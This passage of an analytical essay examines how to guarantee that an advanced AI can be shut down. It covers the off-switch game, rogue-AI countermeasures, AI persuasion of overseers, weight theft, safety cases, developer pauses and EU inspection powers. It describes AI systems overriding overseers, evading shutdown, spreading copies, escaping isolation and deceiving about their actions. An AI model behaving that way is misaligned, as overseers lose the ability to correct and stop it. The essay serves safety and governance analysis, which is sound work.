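Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead make the robot unsure what people want. In their game, the robot tries to maximise value for a human overseer but doesn't know how much a particular action is worth to her. It can act at once, without giving her a say. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, by telling her its plan and waiting for her to permit the action or switch the robot off.

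Suppose a robot is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to its human overseer. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 on average. If the overseer always judges correctly, she will permit the action when it is worth +10 and stop it when it is worth −8, so deferring to her is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving the off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational overseer is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. The robot can learn something about what she wants from her decision, but not from a power cut caused by lightning.

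A robot's incentive to defer to its overseer can disappear if she makes mistakes. If an action is certainly worth +10 and she wrongly forbids it 30% of the time, deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 and acting is worth 10, so a robot devoted to her interests would ignore her. People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

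A robot that is uncertain enough can do better by deferring, even to an overseer who makes mistakes. Suppose the action is again worth +10 or −8 with equal chance, and she misjudges good and bad actions alike 30% of the time. Deferring is then worth 2.3 on average, compared with 1 for acting without her. But the robot becomes less willing to defer as it becomes more confident, and with these figures it would override her once it was more than about 65% sure that the action was good. A machine that learns people's preferences, or merely becomes overconfident about them, may therefore stop deferring even if it isn't hostile. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

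All of these results assume that the AI is trying to benefit the overseer. An AI with opposed goals gains whatever the overseer loses. If it knows that an action would reduce her payoff by 8, acting is worth 8 to the AI, while deferring is worth nothing because a competent overseer will forbid the action. The same good judgement that made deferring worthwhile for the cooperative robot therefore gives this AI a reason to avoid her.

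| Situation | Value to the AI of acting | Of switching off | Of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI, action good or bad with equal chance, perfect overseer | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| The same, but the overseer is wrong 30% of the time | 1 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Cooperative AI, action certainly good, overseer forbids it 30% of the time | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Opposed AI, action certainly harmful to people, perfect overseer | 8 | 0 | 0 |

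An AI can lose its incentive to defer to a human overseer even if its goals aren't opposed to people's interests. Suppose an AI is indifferent to those interests, an action is worth 6 to it, and the overseer is equally likely to permit or forbid the action. Acting is then worth 6 to the AI, while deferring is worth 3 on average, because it gets nothing if the overseer forbids the action. An AI with indifferent or opposed goals might still defer when it expected the overseer to agree, so a record of deference is weak evidence about an AI's goals.

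Other work on corrigibility also depends on what the designers have built into the agent. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, constructs a safety layer that makes even very advanced agents accept changes to their goals and gives them an incentive to protect the layer. His proof covers a large set of "non-hostile universes", and he warns that a hostile one may contain forces strong enough to break the layer. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, seeks to prove corrigibility for agents with suitable core values. Such proofs can guide designers, but they don't cover an agent that lacks those values or that layer, and no general test can confirm the behaviour of every program. Under the extreme threat model, the guarantee therefore can't depend on the AI accepting shutdown, and people must be able to force a shutdown.

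### Stopping an AI that has spread

A model is easiest to shut down when it runs in one building and its operators control the power supply. Shutdown is much harder when copies run on machines that belong to other people, whether the AI or a thief put them there. Suppose defenders have a 99% chance of finding and removing any given copy. With 1,000 copies and independent chances, they should expect to miss ten, and their chance of removing every copy is about 0.004%. Large models need a lot of specialised hardware, which limits where copies can run and makes them easier to find. But any surviving copy may be able to spread again.

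*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines an extreme version of this problem. It assumes an AI that has spread around the world or soon will, threatens an imminent catastrophe, and can survive without human maintainers. It then considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice.

One option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each detonation would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations. Nobody knows how much equipment this would disable. A building with metal siding and no windows would cut the field inside it to a tenth of its strength outside. Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate. The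 pulses could also wreck the power grids and computers that people would need to fight what remained of the AI.

Another option is to shut down the internet, so that the AI could no longer spread or coordinate its copies. The internet has few central points where anyone could do this. Twelve organisations run the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. If they shut those servers down, it might take a day for most lookups to fail, because many other computers keep copies of the records, and a capable AI may not need the names at all. Cutting physical connections would be slower, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would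 probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would still work.

Vermeer also considers releasing specialised AI tools that would compete with the rogue AI for computing power or hunt it down. These tools don't exist yet, and people might lose control of them too. He concludes that existing technical options are unlikely to be reliable, which makes prevention far more important. His analysis is preliminary and leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre. These would do less damage and could work well against an AI that had not spread far.

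Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from each affected machine and organise that work without the internet. They would then need to tell clean machines and backups from compromised ones before reconnecting them, or the AI could return. Recovery therefore depends on preparation, including communications and backup systems that don't rely on the affected networks.

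### Deciding before it is too late

Having the means to stop an AI is little use if officials spend the available time working out what has happened. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which participants played senior US national security officials. At the start of the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later, investigators attributed it to uncontrolled AI agents that were spreading worldwide.

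The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they thought the attack would be an act of war and wanted to deter further moves around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They did not think the United States could do both. They found a few measures that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

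In all four exercises, participants wanted to shut down systems that might be infected, but they thought the government's ability to do so was poor. They did not know which systems were most at risk or how to coordinate with the companies that owned them. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into machines, although two groups worried about the effects on security and civil rights. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts rather than current or former officials, and each exercise lasted only two hours, so the results are better evidence of what decision-makers would want to know than of what a government would do.

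The delay in the scenario was far longer than the human reaction time that worries Wang and colleagues. If an AI doubled its number of copies every day, it would have 128 times as many after a week spent on attribution. Faster human reactions would help little, because most of the delay comes from noticing the problem, identifying its cause and finding someone with the legal power to act.

Dependence on the AI can add further delay. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion, and a shutdown would certainly prevent it but would cost $1 billion. On a simple comparison of expected costs, the operator should shut the AI down once she thinks the chance of disaster is above 1%. If hospitals, banks and power companies come to rely on the AI, and the cost of shutdown rises to $30 billion, by the same comparison she should wait until the chance is above 30%. She is no less careful, but she needs much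 stronger evidence, and the AI keeps running while she gathers it. A hostile AI could gain this protection by being useful. Users can reduce the problem by keeping manual backups and practising with them, which makes shutdown cheaper.

### Persuading the person at the switch

In *Human Control*, the AI acts before the person decides whether to order a shutdown, so what it tells her may affect her decision. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how persuasive AI models and skilled people are, using four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants.

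In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated the position again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, except for a baseline group of ordinary members of the public.

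| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned and used a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but they still did worse than the AI. In the main analysis, none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

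The AI's lead seems to come from how much information it can supply. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very poor at noticing their partner's false claims.

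The AI could influence behaviour as well as opinions. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. They also found no lasting effect on donations.

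None of the experiments involved a decision to shut down an AI. The participants were paid volunteers discussing public policy or charity with a stranger. A trained operator who knew that the AI had an interest in her decision would probably be harder to persuade. The effects faded, but that gives her little protection, because an AI that wanted to avoid shutdown might need to delay her for only an hour.

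The finding about speed suggests that overseers could limit how much the AI writes to them while they consider a shutdown. This would help only partly, since the slowed AI was still as persuasive as coached elite debaters. It would be safer for overseers to agree on the conditions for shutdown in advance and stop listening to the AI once those conditions are met.

The number of people who must agree to a shutdown also matters. Suppose a shutdown is needed, five people have a say in it, and the AI has a 30% chance of talking each of them out of it. If all five must agree, the shutdown goes ahead only 17% of the time. If any one of them can order it, the AI prevents it only 0.24% of the time. As with the signing of rules, these figures assume the five cases are independent. Letting any one person order a shutdown also lets any careless or corrupt insider cause an outage, a serious drawback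 if hospitals depend on the system.

### When overseers understand less than the AI

An overseer who resists persuasion still has to judge what the AI is doing. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that theories of government assume "cognitive comparability", a rough equality of understanding between governors and governed. Central bankers, for example, know more about monetary policy than legislators do. But even if the bankers explain themselves badly, legislators and their economists can see whether inflation is on target, question the bankers and replace them.

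Rost argues that such checks would fail together if an AI's understanding far exceeded that of its overseers, because every check depends on the overseers' ability to evaluate the AI. Three independent checks that each miss 10% of serious faults together miss only 0.1%. But if all three rely on one group's understanding of the AI, and that group misses 10% of serious faults, the three together also miss 10%.

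Rost considers a superintelligent AI to which people have given official authority over a limited field, such as checking compliance with a treaty. He assumes that it at least tries to carry out its mandate. Some of his objections concern its right to rule, including whether citizens could follow its reasons and whether its power would dominate them even if it behaved well. These objections apply only to an AI that people have put in charge. The point about shared dependence applies even to an AI with no authority. An operator, an auditor and a regulator who all rely on the same explanation of a model provide less protection than their number suggests, and a hostile AI would create more problems for them to miss than the well-meaning one Rost imagines.

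Rost defines the AI as far beyond human abilities, which may seem to build the failure into the definition. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions, such as central banks and courts that use sentencing software. That is a fair defence of the tests, but his strongest conclusions still require that humans couldn't understand the AI's reasoning even if they saw it. The argument is also weaker where checking an answer is easier than finding it, as with mathematical proofs. People can cut the power to the AI without understanding it, though knowing when to do so often requires understanding.

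Rost sees a paradox in corrigibility, since it asks a superintelligent AI to accept limits that it could overcome. The AI might share people's view that it should accept them, or reach that view through its own reasoning, but a hostile AI would do neither. An AI that couldn't overcome the limits would not be the kind he describes. Wang and colleagues propose the remaining possibility, a design whose limits hold however intelligent the AI is. Rost thinks nobody has yet demonstrated such a design for a system that capable.

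He also argues that people must be able to override an AI without needing abilities they don't have. A time limit comes close to meeting this requirement. Roman dictators could hold office for no more than six months, and the AI in Rost's case needs people to reauthorise it periodically. If an AI's permission to run expires unless someone renews it, the AI stops by default, and nobody has to detect a fault or win an argument first. The timer has to be outside the AI's control, and it can't stop copies on other people's machines. People also have to be willing to let the permission expire. Rost points out that emergency powers have often outlasted the emergencies that justified them, and an organisation that can't function without its AI may renew the permission every time without asking whether it should.

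## What a guarantee would demand of developers

For now, the company that built an AI usually decides whether it keeps running, and it also controls most of the conditions a guarantee depends on. The proof in *Governable AI*, for example, applies only if nobody tampers with the hardware, the signing keys stay secret and people have written adequate rules. A developer that wants to rely on such a proof has to meet these conditions and maintain them even when capable people try to undermine them.

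### Protecting the weights from theft

A guarantee covers the copy of a model that runs under the enforcement mechanism, but a thief can run a stolen copy without it, and can do so cheaply. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, and puts the cost of the computing needed to run a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments).

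RAND's team interviewed 32 experts and sorted attackers into five categories by the money, skill and infrastructure behind an operation. Attackers in each category can do everything that those in the weaker categories can. A company reaches a given security level (SL) when it can protect its weights from attackers in the matching category.

| Level | Attackers the company can keep out |
|---|---|
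| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

To decide what each level requires, the team listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and military takeover. Experts rated how feasible each attack was for each category of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. A defence is generally required from the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it stops. Eight of the attacks are probably feasible only for state operations, so a company could meet SL3 without defending against them.

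The scores describe a single operation against a company with ordinary security. If an attack has a 10% chance of success and 20 independent groups try it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. The experts also disagreed more about what states can do than about what criminals can, and RAND assumes that states have methods unknown to outside specialists. Even SL5 is therefore not a guarantee. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines it as security that "could plausibly thwart" such operations, which is much weaker than a proof.

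RAND's benchmark for SL5 has the company keep its weights on a completely isolated network, with strict limits on outside connections. These limits slow research as well as theft. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the company caps outgoing traffic at 1 megabyte per second. A thief on the network would need 23 days to copy the weights out. The cap still leaves room for more than 100,000 words of answers a second, so customers might not notice it. But researchers who wanted to send a saved version of the model to another site would also have to wait 23 days. Carrying it on a drive would be quicker, but would give an insider the chance to steal the weights the same way.

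The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has 43 controls and aims for protection against states by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues start with the buildings, hardware and staff that companies must plan years ahead, and they accept that security has to leave room for productive work. Nevo, who led the RAND study, proposes a national effort to reach that level in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. His proposal would make little sense if companies had already reached it. So in late 2026, no developer should base a guarantee on the assumption that a determined state can't steal its weights.

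An intrusion at Anthropic in October shows that ordinary business systems lag far behind. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, a security company called Cathedral used AI agents to get into some of Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems, after its human researchers had failed for several days. Anthropic said that Cathedral did not reach the weights or source code, and that it shut off the access on the day Cathedral reported it. If Cathedral did not reach those files, Anthropic had separated its most valuable files from the rest, as it should. But Cathedral is a small start-up, so its failure to reach the weights is weak evidence that a state would fail too. Anthropic has since reported finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety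 and Security*.

A developer that protects its model's weights can still lose the knowledge of how to make them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways of stealing such knowledge, and notes that a person can pass some of it on in a brief conversation, which a cap on network traffic can't prevent. A rival that learns the method still has to pay for the training, but the original developer never has control over the resulting model.

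### Keeping the trusted base small

The trusted base of a large AI company includes its chips, its operating systems, the software that spreads a training run across thousands of processors, the programs that serve customers, and everyone who can alter any of these. The training systems matter as much as the public ones because a model may already be running code and using tools during training. Limits that begin at release would therefore come too late.

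OpenAI has rebuilt much of its research infrastructure since July 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes training models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, while teams of the company's strongest models look for ways out. OpenAI also monitors all internal use of models that have tools, because it no longer thinks isolation alone is enough. Several layers are better than one when each might fail, but every layer is software that OpenAI has tested rather than proved correct, and a stronger model might find a way out that today's models miss.

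The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted gave high priority to hardware that would shrink the trusted base. They ranked confidential computing fourth in importance. It uses protected areas of a chip to keep weights and code secret while a program is using them. If the chip works as designed, an administrator who controls the rest of the machine can't read them. The experts ranked a tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights eighth, just above formal verification. None of these is among the six priorities they considered most cost-effective, a list headed by a shared library of security tools and by specifications for expert attack tests. Companies that want the most protection per dollar therefore have reason to start with that list, though tests and libraries can't provide the certainty that a guarantee needs.

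Large developers can afford to prove small components correct. At seL4's $400 per line, a checker of 10,000 lines would cost about $4 million, not counting tools. That is about 0.005% of the $81 billion Anthropic raised when it sold shares to the public in November, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The main difficulty for such a company is designing its systems so that people have to trust only those 10,000 lines.

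Using AI to write proofs should reduce the effort further. Moon and Varshney had AI models write the proof for their small agent framework, but that doesn't show how much effort AI would save on a kernel, where the parts interact much more. People would also still have to check the specifications.

AI is also writing the code that people would have to trust. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a Freedom Bunker article hostile to Anthropic, reports that the company's model, Claude, writes more than 80% of the code merged into the company's systems. If some of that code enforces limits on Claude's successors, the trusted base includes Claude's work. A proof would be especially useful here because a small checker can verify the proof regardless of who wrote the code. Without one, the company depends on people to review code that AI writes much faster than they can read it.

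### Insiders and the custody of keys

RAND's experts disagreed about many attacks, but they generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk. An outsider may bribe or blackmail an employee, or have an accomplice apply for a job.

A company can lower this risk by letting fewer people copy the weights. Suppose each person who can copy them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing that power in a given year. If 500 people have it, the chance that at least one misuses it is 39%. If 20 people have it, the chance is 2%. If copying requires two people, at least two of the 20 must be corrupt, and the chance is about 0.02%. These figures assume that each person acts independently, but a foreign service that has recruited one employee may use her to recruit another.

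Restricting access in this way need not stop most research. RAND points out that people usually need to run a model rather than read all its weights, so a company can give them an interface that answers requests but resists copying. Some research does require direct access to the weights, especially work on what happens inside a model, and most of the burden would fall on those researchers.

The same reasoning applies to the keys that approve new rules or new enforcement software. Requiring three signatures out of five achieves little if the same five executives hold every set of keys, because an attacker who corrupts three of them can use every set. Separate groups should therefore hold the keys that unlock the weights, those that approve rules and those that approve enforcement software. The company could also give some keys to an outside body. This would protect against corrupt or reckless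 management, but if that body responded slowly, it could delay an urgent repair.

Outside oversight increases the number of people with inside access to a developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive writes that the company has begun to work with embedded evaluators, independent experts with "employee-like access" who assess its safety practices (Amodei, 2026). Their access makes them more useful but also more attractive to spies. In April 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a group had used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without authorisation, with the credentials of someone at a contractor that evaluates the company's models. Anthropic said it had no indication that its own systems were affected. This is a reason to vet evaluators and limit what each can copy, but a poor reason to exclude them, since without them the public would have to rely on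 the company's own account of its safety practices.

AI agents that work inside a company are insiders too. They may hold staff credentials and work on the systems meant to restrain them. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked the study of attacks by an AI on its own infrastructure fifth for cost-effectiveness. A background check can't establish an agent's loyalty. Thousands of copies of one model may also share the same fault, so requiring two agents to approve an action gives much less protection than requiring two people to approve it.

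### Arguing for safety before training

A developer that can't prove its system is safe can still argue for its safety in a safety case. Builders of other dangerous technology have long used such cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. A case starts with a main claim and the setting in which it applies. The writer divides the claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each, and explains why the smaller claims together establish the main one.

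Suppose a company wants to continue a training run for four weeks. Its main claim is that the run will not cause unacceptable harm to anyone outside the company in that time. It might support this with the following claims and evidence.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model can't reach outside systems | Inspection of the network, and attack tests |
| Staff will learn of any attempt | Planted incidents, and how many the monitors caught |
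| Staff can stop the run in time | Timed drills |
| Nobody will rely on the model's output before checking it | Records of where the output goes |

Reviewers can then dispute a particular piece of evidence or ask what the company has left out. This example omits theft of the weights, and no amount of evidence for the four claims would make up for that.

The evidence also goes out of date because training changes the model. Even if test attacks fail in the first week, the model may be more capable by the fourth. OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as capabilities grow, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A case for continued training should therefore state how capable the model may become before the company must make a new case.

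The idea of arguing for safety before release is not new. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) covered decisions to develop a system as well as to deploy it, and counted training as development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for a model that reached its "Critical" level, whether or not the company planned to release it. OpenAI went further in September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from scores. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

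The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* gives more detail. Several senior managers, such as a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time, training would pause automatically. The company would also track where it used a model's output to train or grade other models, so that it could undo the effects if the model proved misaligned.

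The automatic pause is probably the best of these ideas because it works even when staff are absent, confused or reluctant. The veto is weaker than it looks because all the reviewers work for the company that wants the model. The proposal's stated trigger also doesn't cover pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release.

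Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that developers shouldn't rely on safety cases to decide when to slow down, mainly because nobody yet knows how to make a convincing one for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Reviewers would have to rely on loose judgement under strong commercial pressure, and companies might win approval while continuing much as before. He also compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, which can fail even if the driver knows where the edge is, because the brakes may not work as well as expected.

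Some of this criticism applies less to OpenAI's proposal than to the version Westover attacks, in which a company argues for safety only before deployment. Reviewing a run while it is under way allows an earlier decision. His objection to the evidence is harder to answer. Reviewers can see from a safety case that an argument is weak and still not act on it, and a company may find it easier to write a longer document than to run a safer experiment. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure that OpenAI's plan would be enough but thought it far better than current practice if the company carried it out in full. That view is compatible with Westover's objection. Written cases are worth having because they can expose weak arguments, and a company that can't produce a convincing one has learned that it should wait.

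### Being able and willing to stop

OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Training also stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Thirty-five seconds is a long time for a computer but much shorter than the week that officials in RAND's exercises spent learning who had attacked them. The 35 seconds are counted from when someone gives the instruction, so the figure is evidence that OpenAI can stop its models but not that it would choose to.

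Companies used to promise to halt development if their safeguards couldn't manage the risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found such conditions in company policies. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This made the commitment weakest in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

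Later that year both OpenAI and Anthropic held back work they could have continued. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI halted its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August. OpenAI stopped much more work in September after its internet restrictions failed again.

| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it held back | Reason it gave |
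|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | To strengthen safeguards |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | To work on safety and security |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | More deception than its predecessor, and acting without permission |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, from November to January | To protect the weights and improve alignment |
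| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | To get better at detecting misuse |

The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that internal tests can stop a product. It is weaker evidence about danger, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, treated it as a normal business decision, and a model that misreports its own actions is also a bad product. Anthropic's delay is more unusual. According to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, no specific incident prompted the delay, and the company will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

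Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is 23% of a six-month lead, or 12% of a twelve-month one. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a six-week delay now gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then. Investors seemed untroubled. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed.

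These choices go beyond what Anthropic's February policy appeared to promise, but they don't replace the promise. Amodei still writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Managers remain free not to wait. According to InfoCom, OpenAI complains that its pause hurt its competitive position and that it couldn't tell whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Meanwhile, Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

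Under a standing rule, Anthropic bars any model that advances the frontier from research on future models, apart from safety work, for 14 days after training. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. A fixed wait is crude, because some faults take longer than two weeks to appear and many models have no serious faults. But it guarantees some time for study even when nobody has found a reason for concern, which is when a hostile model would be hardest to stop by other means.

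### Publishing weights is irreversible

A company that publishes a model's weights gives everyone the same power a thief would gain by stealing them. It can't recall, repair or switch off the copies. RAND's security levels leave out published models because protecting one copy is pointless when anyone can download another. RAND also counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, so a company may face the same consequences without choosing to publish.

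Safeguards on the company's own servers, such as monitoring and account bans, don't cover copies of the model run elsewhere. Safeguards trained into the model remain in those copies, but anyone who has the weights can retrain the model. Researchers have tried to make harmful abilities difficult to restore through tamper-resistant training. Their methods have raised the effort needed in some experiments, but nobody has shown that any of them withstands a skilled opponent who can make unlimited attempts in private. A developer should assume that a dangerous ability it has trained into a model and then suppressed may return after release.

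Publishing a model still has large benefits. Outside researchers can study it directly, small companies can build on it, and a hospital that runs its own copy doesn't depend on a supplier that might withdraw the service. In the sense used for governability, that hospital has more control over its AI than a customer of such a supplier does. But nobody can control all the copies together once the model is published.

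The case for waiting depends on how likely the harm is. Suppose publishing a model is worth 100 if it is harmless but causes a loss of 5,000 if it has a dangerous ability, and there is a 5% chance that it does. Publishing now is then worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 5,000 = −155 on average. If waiting a year reduces the benefit to 80 but shows for certain whether the model is dangerous, waiting is worth 0.95 × 80 = 76. If the chance of danger is only 0.1%, publishing now is worth about 95 and waiting about 80. The two options are equal when the chance is about 0.4%. Waiting is worth less in practice than in this example, because no real test gives certainty. But the example suggests why a developer can reasonably publish a weak model at once and hold back a powerful one.

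### When the demands cost more than they protect

Developers can reasonably object to several of these demands. Complete isolation would make it very hard to sell a model online, and the revenue pays for security and safety research. Strict secrecy inside a company can prevent the people who study a model's faults from seeing them. Westover, who wants much slower progress, concedes that safety cases could delay the benefits of AI for too long. He adds that blocking dangerous deployments gives companies less reason to run tests in which a model might behave badly, so everyone could end up knowing less about what it can do.

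Developers most often argue that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead. Amodei fears in particular that an authoritarian state would build powerful AI first. This is a serious objection to stopping alone and indefinitely, but a weaker one to a delay of weeks, and weaker still to measures that protect the lead. A company that worries about China, for example, has good reason to secure its model weights. Westover also argues that much Chinese progress follows American work, so slowing American developers would slow Chinese ones to some extent.

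Security spending that loses a company money can still be worthwhile for the public. Suppose better protection costs $1 billion a year and reduces the annual chance of theft from 20% to 5%. If a theft would cost the company $4 billion, the protection saves it an average of $600 million a year, which is less than the protection costs. If the theft would also cost the rest of society $50 billion, the same protection saves society an average of $7.5 billion a year. Managers who decline to pay may be serving their shareholders well, but they leave the public with less protection than it would choose to buy. Gekker and colleagues recommend public investment in security measures like these that companies can't justify commercially.

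## What a guarantee would demand of regulators and states

A regulator can make companies pay for protection they wouldn't otherwise buy, but first it has to find out what they are doing. Most regulation relies on companies to report honestly. Their reports aren't enough for a guarantee against a hostile AI or a dishonest developer, because the developer may be lying, may not know what its own systems have done, or may be repeating what a misaligned AI has told it.

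### What a regulator needs

An inspector who suspects that a company has trained a dangerous model needs a legal right to examine the model, the computers it runs on and its training records. She also needs her own way to check what the company shows her, because it could present a different model from the one it uses, and an AI that manages the company's records could alter them. Ideally, she would test a copy of the model on hardware that her agency controls.

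Her findings are of little use unless somebody can order the company to stop training or using the model, and do so faster than the danger grows. The agency also needs staff who can judge the evidence. Rost's point about unequal understanding applies to regulators too, and an agency that needs the company's experts to interpret the data has lost much of its independence.

There is also no settled method for such inspections. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh among the most important tasks in AI security, so even a regulator with full legal powers would have to work out how to carry out the inspections.

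### Europe's powers since August 2026

The European Union has come closest to meeting these needs. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

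The right of access is strong. *Article 92* of the Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model when a company's answers don't settle whether it complies, or to investigate large-scale risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows inspectors to ask for access to the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure and everything the company's own employees can reach. They can also ask to inspect and change the system's internal state while they interact with the model, which could reveal much more than asking it questions.

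The Commission can make a company switch off logging of what inspectors do when the integrity of an evaluation requires it. A developer that saw the test questions could train its next model to pass them, and an AI that could read the logs might learn that it was being tested. But those logs might also be the only record of an inspector copying the model's weights, so the Commission would be wise to keep a log of its own. Before appointing experts, it must assess their security arrangements and consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. The rule on contracts is sensible, though it may exclude some of the people who know these models best.

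The authority to stop a model is weaker. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall AI models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In an emergency, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it makes a preliminary finding that the company has broken the Act. These powers apply to the EU market, so they don't clearly reach a training run in Texas, and a recall can't delete copies outside Europe.

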